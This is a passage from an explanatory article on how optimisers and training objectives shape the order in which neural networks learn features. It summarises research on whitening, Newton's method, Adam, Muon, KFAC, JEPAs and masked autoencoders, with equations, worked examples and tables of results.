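If there are at least as many input features as examples, whitening makes all the examples perpendicular and equally long. A photograph of a cat is then no more similar to another cat than to a truck. If the whitening calculation includes the test examples, the network's predictions on them are no better than chance. If it uses only the training examples, a test photograph can still resemble some training examples more than others, but the proof shows that the network can generalise only by interpolating between them.

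With more examples than inputs, some information survives. For n examples with d inputs each, everything the network can use fits into about nd − d²/2 numbers before whitening and (n − d)d afterwards. With 1.1 examples per input, whitening removes about five sixths of these numbers. With ten examples per input, it removes about 5%. (This count treats all the numbers alike, although some surely matter more than others for prediction.)

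Wadia and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10. When there were fewer photographs than input dimensions and the whitening included the test set, linear models and three-layer networks performed at chance level, as predicted. More data helped only gradually, and even with about ten times as many photographs as input dimensions, there was still a 20% performance gap between three-layer networks trained with and without whitening. Whitening also harmed a convolutional network, to which the proof doesn't apply.

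But whitening made training much faster. On large datasets, the three-layer networks reached the same training accuracy in about a hundredth as many passes through the data as they needed without whitening.

Newton's method has the same problem, since for linear models it makes the same predictions as gradient descent on whitened data. For very wide networks, the relevant number of dimensions is the number of weights, so there are usually far too few examples to avoid the problem. Wadia and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with the Gauss–Newton method, a close variant of Newton's method. Gauss–Newton reached its best validation loss about a hundred times sooner than gradient descent and had a lower training loss, but its test loss was higher.

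### Correcting only part of the difference

A compromise is to mix Newton's method with gradient descent. Instead of dividing the gradient along each direction by its curvature μ, Wadia and colleagues divide it by

(1 − r)μ + r

where r = 0 gives Newton's method and r = 1 gives gradient descent. In a linear model, μ is the input variance. The table compares the resulting learning speeds, with the speed at a variance of 1 set to 1.

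| Input variance | Gradient descent | Newton's method | Mixture with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |

The mixture removes most of the difference in learning speed between the two larger directions, but learning remains slow along the smallest one, which is the most likely to be mostly noise.

On 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, every mixture reached its best validation loss in fewer steps than gradient descent, and mixtures with r around 0.5 also had a lower test loss than gradient descent. Removing some of the learning-speed bias therefore helped the networks, although removing all of it was harmful.

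### Adam and rare words

Newton's method is impractical for large networks, because its matrix has a row and a column for every weight. *Adam*, for many years the default optimiser in deep learning, uses one number per weight instead. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far per step as weights with large ones.

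This can help with language. In the word-prediction model of Kunstner and Bach, gradient descent is slow to learn about rare words. They compare it with *sign descent*, a simplified Adam that moves every weight up or down by η. A word's frequency scales its gradients without changing their signs, so sign descent moves the weights for rare and common words at the same speed.

When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, it grows with the square root of vocabulary size, which makes sign descent about 100 times as fast for typical vocabularies.

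The square root comes from overshooting. A weight that reaches its target value keeps jumping back and forth by about the step size, η. With a vocabulary of d words, each current word has d such weights, which together add roughly dη² to the loss. Keeping that added loss below a fixed share of the initial loss requires a step size roughly proportional to 1/√d, so training needs more steps as d grows.

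Sign descent's advantage over gradient descent depends on how much of the text is rare words. If the nth most common word had a frequency proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n, a few common words would make up most of the loss. The number of steps gradient descent needs would then stop growing with the vocabulary, while the number sign descent needs would keep growing.

Sign descent also doesn't learn features in order of importance. With uncorrelated features, a weight needs β/η steps to reach its final value, so the feature with the smallest coefficient is learned first. In the imaginary workforce, the order is still experience, education, union membership, even though input variance no longer affects it. The units still matter, since measuring experience in decades rather than years makes its coefficient ten times as large, and its weight then needs ten times as many steps.

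Correcting each weight separately does not remove false credit either. In the correlated pair, both gradients initially have the same sign, so sign descent raises both weights equally until they reach 0.17, when the useless weight starts to fall. Under gradient descent, the useless weight peaked at 0.16. If we standardise the features first, it peaks at 0.375 in standardised units under sign descent, compared with 0.24 under gradient descent, because sign descent raises both weights at the same rate even though the useless feature's gradient is smaller.

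### Muon

*Muon*, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Systems trained with it include the large language model *DeepSeek-V4*.

A layer's gradient is a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into parts. Each part pairs a combination of the layer's inputs with a combination of its outputs, and its *singular value* measures the part's size. Muon averages recent gradients, then sets all the nonzero singular values of the average to approximately 1. The update therefore keeps the directions in the averaged gradient but gives them roughly equal size.

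Unlike whitening, Muon can equalise learning only when the gradient matrix contains several directions. If a linear model has a single output, such as a wage, its gradient has only one singular value. Muon then changes the length of the step but not its direction, so experience and education keep their relative speeds.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon in two-layer linear networks with tiny starting weights and whitened inputs. The main result about Muon comes from earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. As in Saxe and colleagues' analysis, gradient descent learns each pair of input and output directions in a time of roughly 1/s, where s is both the pair's covariance and the final size of its weight.

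In the simplified Muon, both layers' weights for every pair grow at the same constant rate. The product of each pair's two weights is t² until it reaches the pair's strength, s, where it stops. If two pairs have strengths of 4 and 1, both products are 1 at t = 1, so the weaker pair is fully learned and the stronger one only a quarter learned. Muon removes the advantage of stronger pairs, and weaker pairs finish first because their products have a smaller value to reach.

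### A digit and a pixel

To see how this affects which of two features a network uses, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a network could classify the training images perfectly using either the digit's shape or the pixel.

They trained one small convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent and another with Muon. At test time, they removed the pixel from some images and put it in the wrong place in others. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied mostly on shape. The one trained with Muon started using the pixel sooner and ended up relying mainly on it. Adam also did worse than stochastic gradient descent in this test.

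Making the pixel brighter reversed the result. When the pixel in the training images was faint, stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without it, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough. This fits the theory, because a pixel's variance grows with the square of its brightness. Gradient descent favours whichever feature is stronger, the digit or the pixel. Muon weights the two more equally, which helps only if the stronger feature is the wrong one.

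The same reversal appeared when 5% or 10% of the training images lacked the pixel, so it doesn't require the pixel to be perfectly predictive. Both networks had learned both features, since a linear classifier could recover either one from the last hidden layer, but the networks differed in how much each feature influenced the answer.

The pixel experiment is small, but it's enough to show that Adam and Muon don't always protect against shortcuts. Earlier papers had argued that they do, because they don't concentrate on the strongest feature.

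### Structure that several tasks share

Learning the strongest pattern first can also help a network find a rule that applies to several tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with one hidden layer connecting seven input sources to seven output destinations. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and a given number always had to produce the same output vector. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination.

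Stochastic gradient descent learned a solution that also worked for the other 35 combinations. The simplified Muon fitted the 14 combinations perfectly but did badly on the rest.

The likely reason is that a pathway that serves all the sources gets gradients from every combination in the training set, whereas one that serves a single combination gets gradients only from that combination. Under gradient descent, the shared pathway therefore grows faster and removes the error before the separate ones develop. Making the singular values equal removes this speed advantage.

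They found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model generalised to steps of −2 when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but not with Muon, Adam or AdamW (Adam with a different form of weight decay).

This second result is fragile, because stochastic gradient descent also failed when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally contain. Language models usually have all three, so the experiment is weak evidence that Muon makes them worse at finding shared rules.

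### Small batches can restore an order

The theory of equal-speed learning assumes exact gradients, but Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential* that noise from small batches can change the result.

Suppose an update uses only the sign of a gradient, and the gradient contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the true gradient is 0.1, the noise often reverses the sign, and the average update is 0.08. If the true gradient is 0.2, the average is 0.16. If it is 3, the sign is nearly always right and the average is 0.997. So when the noise is much larger than the gradient, the average update is roughly proportional to the gradient again.

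Jacobs and Burkholz apply this to two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs. With a lot of noise and a suitable rescaling of time, the weight u for a pair of strength s follows

du/dt = √u × (s − u)

When the starting weight is tiny, the time to learn a given fraction is proportional to 1/√s. The table shows what happens if one pair is four times as strong as another.

| Update rule | Learning time proportional to | Stronger pair learned |
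|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | about 1/s | about 4 times as fast |
| Simplified Muon, exact gradients | √s | half as fast |
| Simplified Muon, very noisy gradients | 1/√s | twice as fast |

Noise restores the order in which features are learned, but only part of the gap between them. Additional layers widen that gap. The theory still assumes whitened inputs, so the restored order depends on strength rather than input variance.

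The experiments with large networks are less direct. Jacobs and Burkholz measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses significantly. When they trained an image transformer on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank. The same was true of a language model with 162 million weights, but quadrupling its batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they increased the learning rate in proportion. A lower final rank is also only indirect evidence that the network learned its features one at a time.

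Small batches don't always restore enough of the order to matter. In the pixel experiment, the model trained with Muon relied on the pixel even with batches of only 64 images.

### Spectral updates with a misleading spike

Whitened inputs have the same variance in every direction, so they can't show whether Muon reduces a preference for high-variance inputs. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies inputs with a spike, a high-variance direction, that is unrelated to the target.

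The task is *phase retrieval*, in which the target is the square of a weighted sum of the inputs, plus noise. The model is a two-layer network that squares the output of each hidden unit and sums the results. The spike has variance λ, and every other direction, including the one that determines the target, has variance 1.

Early in training, gradient descent makes the squared weights grow exponentially, at rates that follow from the paper's equations:

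- signal direction: 24
- spike: 8λ
- every other direction: 8

The spike grows faster than the signal if the spike's variance is above 3. With a variance of 11, it grows at a rate of 88, so the network's weights soon point mostly along a useless direction. They turn towards the signal only after the spike has stopped growing.

The spike grows early because of the target's average. The target is a square, so it is never negative, and a network with tiny weights predicts too little on average. The network can raise its predictions fastest by using the direction with the most variance. The model has no constant term, but if it had one that already matched the average, the gradient along the spike would start at zero. Some of the misalignment is therefore specific to this model, much like the problems that uncentred inputs cause in linear regression.

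Braun and colleagues compare gradient descent with *spectral gradient descent*, the same simplified Muon, which sets the singular values to 1 and has no momentum. Under spectral gradient descent, all directions initially grow at the same rate, whatever their variance. The spike and the other useless directions soon stop growing, while the signal continues to grow.

If the spike's variance is comparable to the number of inputs, d, the proven upper limits on training time scale as d log d steps for gradient descent and √d steps for the spectral method. For a much weaker spike, the spectral method's limit is no longer lower, but because these are only upper limits, they don't show which method is faster in that case.

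In simulations with 300 inputs, 100 hidden units and batches of 5,000 examples, Braun and colleagues trained networks for 1,000 steps with either gradient descent or the spectral method. With a strong spike, gradient descent failed to find the signal at moderately large learning rates, while the spectral method succeeded over a wider range of rates.

Another experiment used inputs whose variances followed a power law, with the signal among the low-variance directions. Gradient descent stayed almost perpendicular to the signal throughout. The spectral method moved away from the signal at first, then aligned with it much better than gradient descent did. The loss fluctuated wildly for both methods and didn't clearly fall, so someone watching only the loss might have missed the difference.

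### Correcting each layer separately

*KFAC* approximates Newton's method one layer at a time by multiplying each layer's gradient by two small matrices, one on each side. The first is the inverse covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which corrects for their correlations and unequal variances. The second makes a similar correction on the output side.

Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, test whether this helps a two-layer network find the right direction in its first step. The target is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs, plus noise. The vector of coefficients in that sum, β, is equally likely to point in any direction.

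The first gradient step moves the hidden layer towards the inputs' covariances with the target, which are proportional to Σβ, not β. With plenty of data and a large number of inputs, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is

(average input variance) / √(average squared input variance)

This is 1 only if all the variances are equal. KFAC multiplies the gradient by Σ⁻¹, which turns Σβ back into β.

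The main simulation has 6,000 examples and 200 inputs, half with variance 1 + ε and half with variance 1 − ε. With the effect of the limited sample included, the formula gives gradient descent a cosine of 0.95 at ε = 0, 0.86 at ε = 0.5 and 0.69 as ε approaches 1. In the simulation, gradient descent's alignment also got worse as the variances became more unequal, while KFAC stayed accurate.

These results are compatible with those of Wadia and colleagues. With 30 examples per input, whitening removes little information, and because the coefficient vector has no preferred direction, favouring high-variance inputs has no benefit. With fewer examples than inputs, whitening could be harmful.

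In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the learned features were useful for a new task. They trained two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 15 outputs and 8 hidden features, then kept the first layer and refitted the second on the new task. Both tasks depended on the same 8 features, but their inputs had different covariance matrices. Several methods reached a low training loss, but KFAC recovered the shared features best and had the lowest error on the new task. Adam helped only slightly.

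*Batch normalisation*, which rescales values using each batch's statistics, lowered the training loss of one of the other methods but didn't help it recover the shared features. Whitening has a similar problem. If the true features are Gx, where x is the input vector, a network trained on whitened inputs has to learn GΣ^(1/2) instead of G, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the first task's inputs. The learned matrix is therefore wrong for a second task whose inputs are whitened separately. Applying the first task's whitening to both tasks would avoid this. KFAC avoids it too, because it changes the updates, not the inputs.

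## Can the training objective change which feature comes first?

KFAC and Muon change how a model responds to its errors. Changing what the model has to predict can also change the order in which it learns features. The clearest examples come from *self-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting one part or version of an example (a *view*) from another. People then reuse the learned representation for tasks such as recognising objects.

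In a masked autoencoder, an encoder turns the visible part of an image into a representation, and a decoder predicts the hidden pixels from it. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) predicts representations instead of pixels. Its encoder processes two views of an image, and a small predictor network estimates the second view's representation from the first one's.

In a JEPA, the encoder also produces the target, so the task becomes trivial if every image gets the same representation. A common safeguard, the *stop-gradient*, treats the target as fixed when calculating each update.

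Balestriero and LeCun's image experiments suggested that reconstructing pixels favours high-variance components that matter little for recognition. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) explains how a JEPA with a stop-gradient could avoid this.

### A difference of one exponent

Littwin and colleagues study linear encoders with L layers, followed by a one-layer decoder or predictor. Every feature appears in both an input view and a target view. A feature's variance in the input view is λ, and the covariance between its values in the two views is s. The ratio β = s/λ is how much its value in the target view changes per unit change in the input view. There are no labels, so β measures how well a feature predicts itself across views.

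Let w be the encoder's overall weight on a feature, which is the product of the weights in its L layers. In suitable units of time, the weights grow as follows:

autoencoder: dw/dt = s × w^(2 − 1/L) − λw³

JEPA: dw/dt = s × w^(3 − 1/L) − λw³

With a one-layer encoder, the autoencoder's equation is the two-layer growth equation du/dt = 2u(s − λu) again, with u = w².

The JEPA's first term has one more power of w because its target is the encoded feature, w × y, instead of the raw feature, y. The target's covariance with the input is therefore ws instead of s. When the encoder has barely started to represent a feature, w is small and the JEPA has almost nothing to predict, so w grows much more slowly at first.

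In a simulation, Littwin and colleagues trained autoencoders and JEPAs with five-layer encoders, 100 units wide, on random data. When features with higher covariances also had higher coefficients, both methods learned the features in the same order. When features with higher covariances had lower coefficients, the autoencoder kept that order and the JEPA completely reversed it. A feature's variance is its covariance divided by its coefficient (λ = s/β), so the high-covariance features in the second dataset also had the most variance, and the JEPA learned the lowest-variance features first.

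### Why the coefficient matters more in a deep JEPA

In both equations, the first term makes the weight grow and the second slows it down. Dividing the second term by the first shows how strong the braking is:

autoencoder: w^(1 + 1/L)/β

JEPA: w^(1/L)/β

With w = 0.00001 at the start of training, a five-layer encoder has w^(1/L) = 0.1. For a feature with a coefficient of 0.2, the JEPA's braking term is then already half as large as its growth term. In the autoencoder, the braking term is only 0.0005% as large as the growth term. The autoencoder's weights therefore grow for most of training at a speed that depends only on s, while the JEPA slows low-coefficient features from the start.

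In the two-feature example, feature 1 has λ = 10, β = 0.2 and s = 2, and feature 2 has λ = 1, β = 1 and s = 1. In a video, feature 1 could be a steady pattern with variance 2 plus independent noise with variance 8 in each frame, and feature 2 could be a steady pattern without noise. The noise increases feature 1's variance and lowers its coefficient, but doesn't change its covariance between frames.

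The covariance rule puts feature 1 first, and the coefficient rule puts feature 2 first. The next table gives the time feature 1's encoder weight takes to reach half its final value, divided by the time feature 2's takes. A ratio below 1 means feature 1 is learned faster. Both encoder weights start at 0.00001.

| Encoder layers | Autoencoder | JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
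| 5 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.79 |

The autoencoder learns feature 1 about twice as fast at every depth, in line with its covariance. The JEPA also learns feature 1 first when the encoder is shallow, but the order reverses at about five layers. With eight layers, the JEPA's weight on feature 1 shrinks from the start.

So the claim that a JEPA learns high-coefficient features first is a simplification. In Littwin and colleagues' formula for the JEPA's learning time, the leading term is proportional to 1/s, and the coefficient enters only in the next term. At any fixed depth, covariance determines the order if the starting weights are small enough. Depth makes the coefficient matter more because, for the same overall weight w, each layer's weight is larger. The networks in the simulation had five layers and random starting weights of ordinary size, which favours a reversal.

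The two methods differ more in their final weights than in their learning times. After full training, the encoder's weight on a feature is β^(L/(L + 1)) in the autoencoder and β^L in the JEPA. With five layers, both methods end with a weight of 1 on feature 2, but the weight on feature 1 is 0.26 in the autoencoder and 0.00032 in the JEPA.

Each feature's variance in the representation is its squared weight times λ. Feature 2 has a variance of 1 in both the autoencoder's representation and the JEPA's. Feature 1 has a variance of 0.68 in the autoencoder's and about 0.000001 in the JEPA's, so a classifier trained on the JEPA's representation by gradient descent would hardly learn to use feature 1.

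### Predictable features and useful features

A feature can have a large coefficient and still contribute little to the target. Suppose a third feature has a variance of 0.01 but is identical in both views, so β = 1. A five-layer JEPA gives it the same final weight as feature 2 and over 3,000 times the weight of feature 1, although feature 1 contributes 40 times as much to the target. The third feature's covariance is tiny, so the JEPA takes 100 times as long to learn it as feature 2, but with enough training its low variance doesn't reduce its weight.

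A predictable feature may also be useless for the task. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) describes several such cases found by others. A JEPA trained on the video game Pong represented the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. In another experiment, a small pattern added to the images took up most of the representation when it stayed the same throughout each sequence, but the JEPA ignored it when it changed in every frame. A JEPA can therefore favour a shortcut with hardly any variance, as long as it is stable.

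The growth equations also assume that features are uncorrelated within a view and that each feature predicts only itself in the other view. Littwin and colleagues expect real data to depart considerably from these assumptions. The derivation needs specially matched starting weights too, although their simulations with ordinary random weights gave similar results.

Levy and colleagues tested what a JEPA learns when one feature predicts another, using sequences of images containing two photographs and a traffic light. At each step they replaced one photograph and changed the light at random, so its next colour was unpredictable. By the coefficient rule, a JEPA should ignore the light. But when the light's colour more often determined which photograph would be replaced next, the colour became easier to read from the JEPA's representation. They conclude that a JEPA selects sets of features that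 predict one another well, which gives the same result as ranking features individually only if the features evolve independently.

In another of their experiments, two pairs of photographs had to share a representation of only three numbers. Making one pair more predictable weakened the representation of the other, even though the other pair had not changed.

These experiments prevented collapse with an explicit penalty on the representation instead of a stop-gradient. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) also uses such a penalty, so Littwin and colleagues' growth equation doesn't directly describe these newer systems.

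The main evidence from real images is indirect. Littwin and colleagues trained a JEPA and a masked autoencoder on ImageNet with the same kind of masking, then compared each network's representations of ordinary photographs with its representations of filtered ones. The JEPA's representations changed less than the autoencoder's when the filter kept only the low-variance components that make up the bottom 25% of the variance. The autoencoder's changed less when the filter kept the top 75%. This fits the theory, but the experiment didn't measure the coefficients, so it can't show that they caused the difference.

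### How hiding pixels changes reconstruction

In a plain autoencoder, which sees the whole image, every coefficient is 1, so s equals λ. Masking makes them differ. Independent noise in a pixel adds to that pixel's variance but can't help predict any other pixel.

Suppose four pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and a fifth has a variance of 4 and is uncorrelated with the rest. The component shared by the four has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is less than 4, so a plain linear autoencoder that can store only one number keeps the fifth pixel.

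Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, solve the masked version exactly. Their linear autoencoder receives an image in which each patch is hidden with probability m and has to reconstruct the whole image. If every patch is a single pixel, their solution ranks the shared component by

2.5² / (2.5(1 − m) + m)

and the fifth pixel by its variance, 4, whatever the value of m. Multiplying either score by 1 − m gives the component's contribution.

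| Share of pixels hidden | Shared component | Fifth pixel | The autoencoder keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 4 | fifth pixel |
| 50% | 3.57 | 4 | fifth pixel |
| 75% | 4.55 | 4 | shared component |

If three of the four related pixels are hidden, the remaining one still provides some information about their values, but the four together provide none about the fifth.

Masking works only if different patches are correlated with one another. Bisulco and colleagues show that otherwise, the masked and plain autoencoders have the same solution. On photographs, hiding more of the image or using larger patches made linear autoencoders rely more on distant pixels. The resulting features helped estimate depth in street scenes. When the representation was small, masked autoencoders that hid 80% of the image beat a plain one at every patch size tested.

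### A hidden feature that principal components miss

In *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026) prove that the difference between masked and plain reconstruction can be much larger than in the five-pixel example. In their data, every input contains a weak trace of one shared feature plus independent noise, and some inputs are much noisier than others. The model is a linear autoencoder that compresses each example to a single number, and its loss counts only the masked inputs.

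For a plain autoencoder, the reward for storing a component is its variance. In the masked version, each input's own variance drops out and only the covariances between different inputs remain. In the five-pixel example, the reward falls from 2.5 to 1.5 for the shared component and from 4 to zero for the fifth pixel, before multiplying both by m(1 − m). (The masked loss also contains a penalty that discourages relying on noisy inputs.)

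Given enough examples per input, the masked autoencoder's weights keep some minimum alignment with the shared feature, however many inputs there are. The plain autoencoder's weights point along the first principal component. Under the theorem's conditions on the noise, this component becomes perpendicular to the shared feature as the number of inputs grows, and a larger fixed number of examples per input doesn't prevent this.

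The advantage depends on the noise being unequal across inputs. When every input is equally noisy, Medina Moreira and colleagues predict that masked and plain reconstruction need the same number of examples and find the shared feature equally well. Littwin and colleagues' analysis of random masking gives a reason. If all pixels have the same variance, a principal component's covariance between the visible and hidden parts is proportional to its variance minus the average variance. Subtracting the same number from every component's variance doesn't change their order, so the autoencoder still learns the largest components first.

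Both proofs about masking describe the solution after full training. The autoencoder's growth equation suggests that masking should also change the order in which features are learned, because s sets the speed of learning and masking removes independent noise from s. The experiments with linear autoencoders don't test this directly.

Finding the shared feature also depends on how often the masks change. Medina Moreira and colleagues calculate that, when the shared feature is weak and half of each example is hidden, reusing one mask per example requires twice as many examples as drawing a new mask every time, and using ten masks per example requires 10% more. In a small test with the language model BERT, the average score over eight language tasks was 62.7 with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with new masks every time.

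### When to reconstruct and when to predict representations

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) shows that masking can make reconstruction less sensitive to noise, but that strong noise is still a bigger problem for reconstruction than for joint-embedding methods. The paper studies linear models that learn from randomly altered copies of each example. Some components of the data are useful and others are pure noise, and the representation has just enough room for the useful ones.

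Suppose a component has variance V in the original data and the alterations add variance A to it. The two families then rank it differently:

reconstruction: V²/(V + A)

joint embedding: V/(V + A)

The joint-embedding model has to give every direction of its representation the same variance, much as whitening does, so a large variance gives a component no advantage. Unlike whitening, which treats all components alike, joint embedding keeps the components that change least when the input is altered.

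The alterations remove a noise component only if they disturb it enough to push its score below the scores of the useful components. Suppose each useful component has a variance of 1 and the alterations add 0.5 to it. The table shows how much variance the alterations must add to a noise component, as a multiple of that component's own variance.

| Variance of the noise component | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
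|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 149 | 0.5 |

Reconstruction is safer when the noise is weak, because it ignores low-variance noise even without alterations designed to disturb that noise. Joint embedding is safer when the noise varies more than the signal. Van Assel and colleagues recommend joint embedding for most real data, where backgrounds and other irrelevant features are often strong.

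More data can't replace suitable alterations in either family. A supervised linear model eventually learns to ignore the noise because the labels don't depend on it. A self-supervised model has no labels, so it can learn to ignore a feature only if the alterations change that feature.

Van Assel and colleagues also compared deep networks on photographs with three kinds of corruption: pixelation, random noise and zoom blur. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the representation fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. DINO and the masked autoencoder both used vision transformers, so the type of network doesn't explain the gap between them. But the two methods alter their training images in different ways, which could account for part of it.
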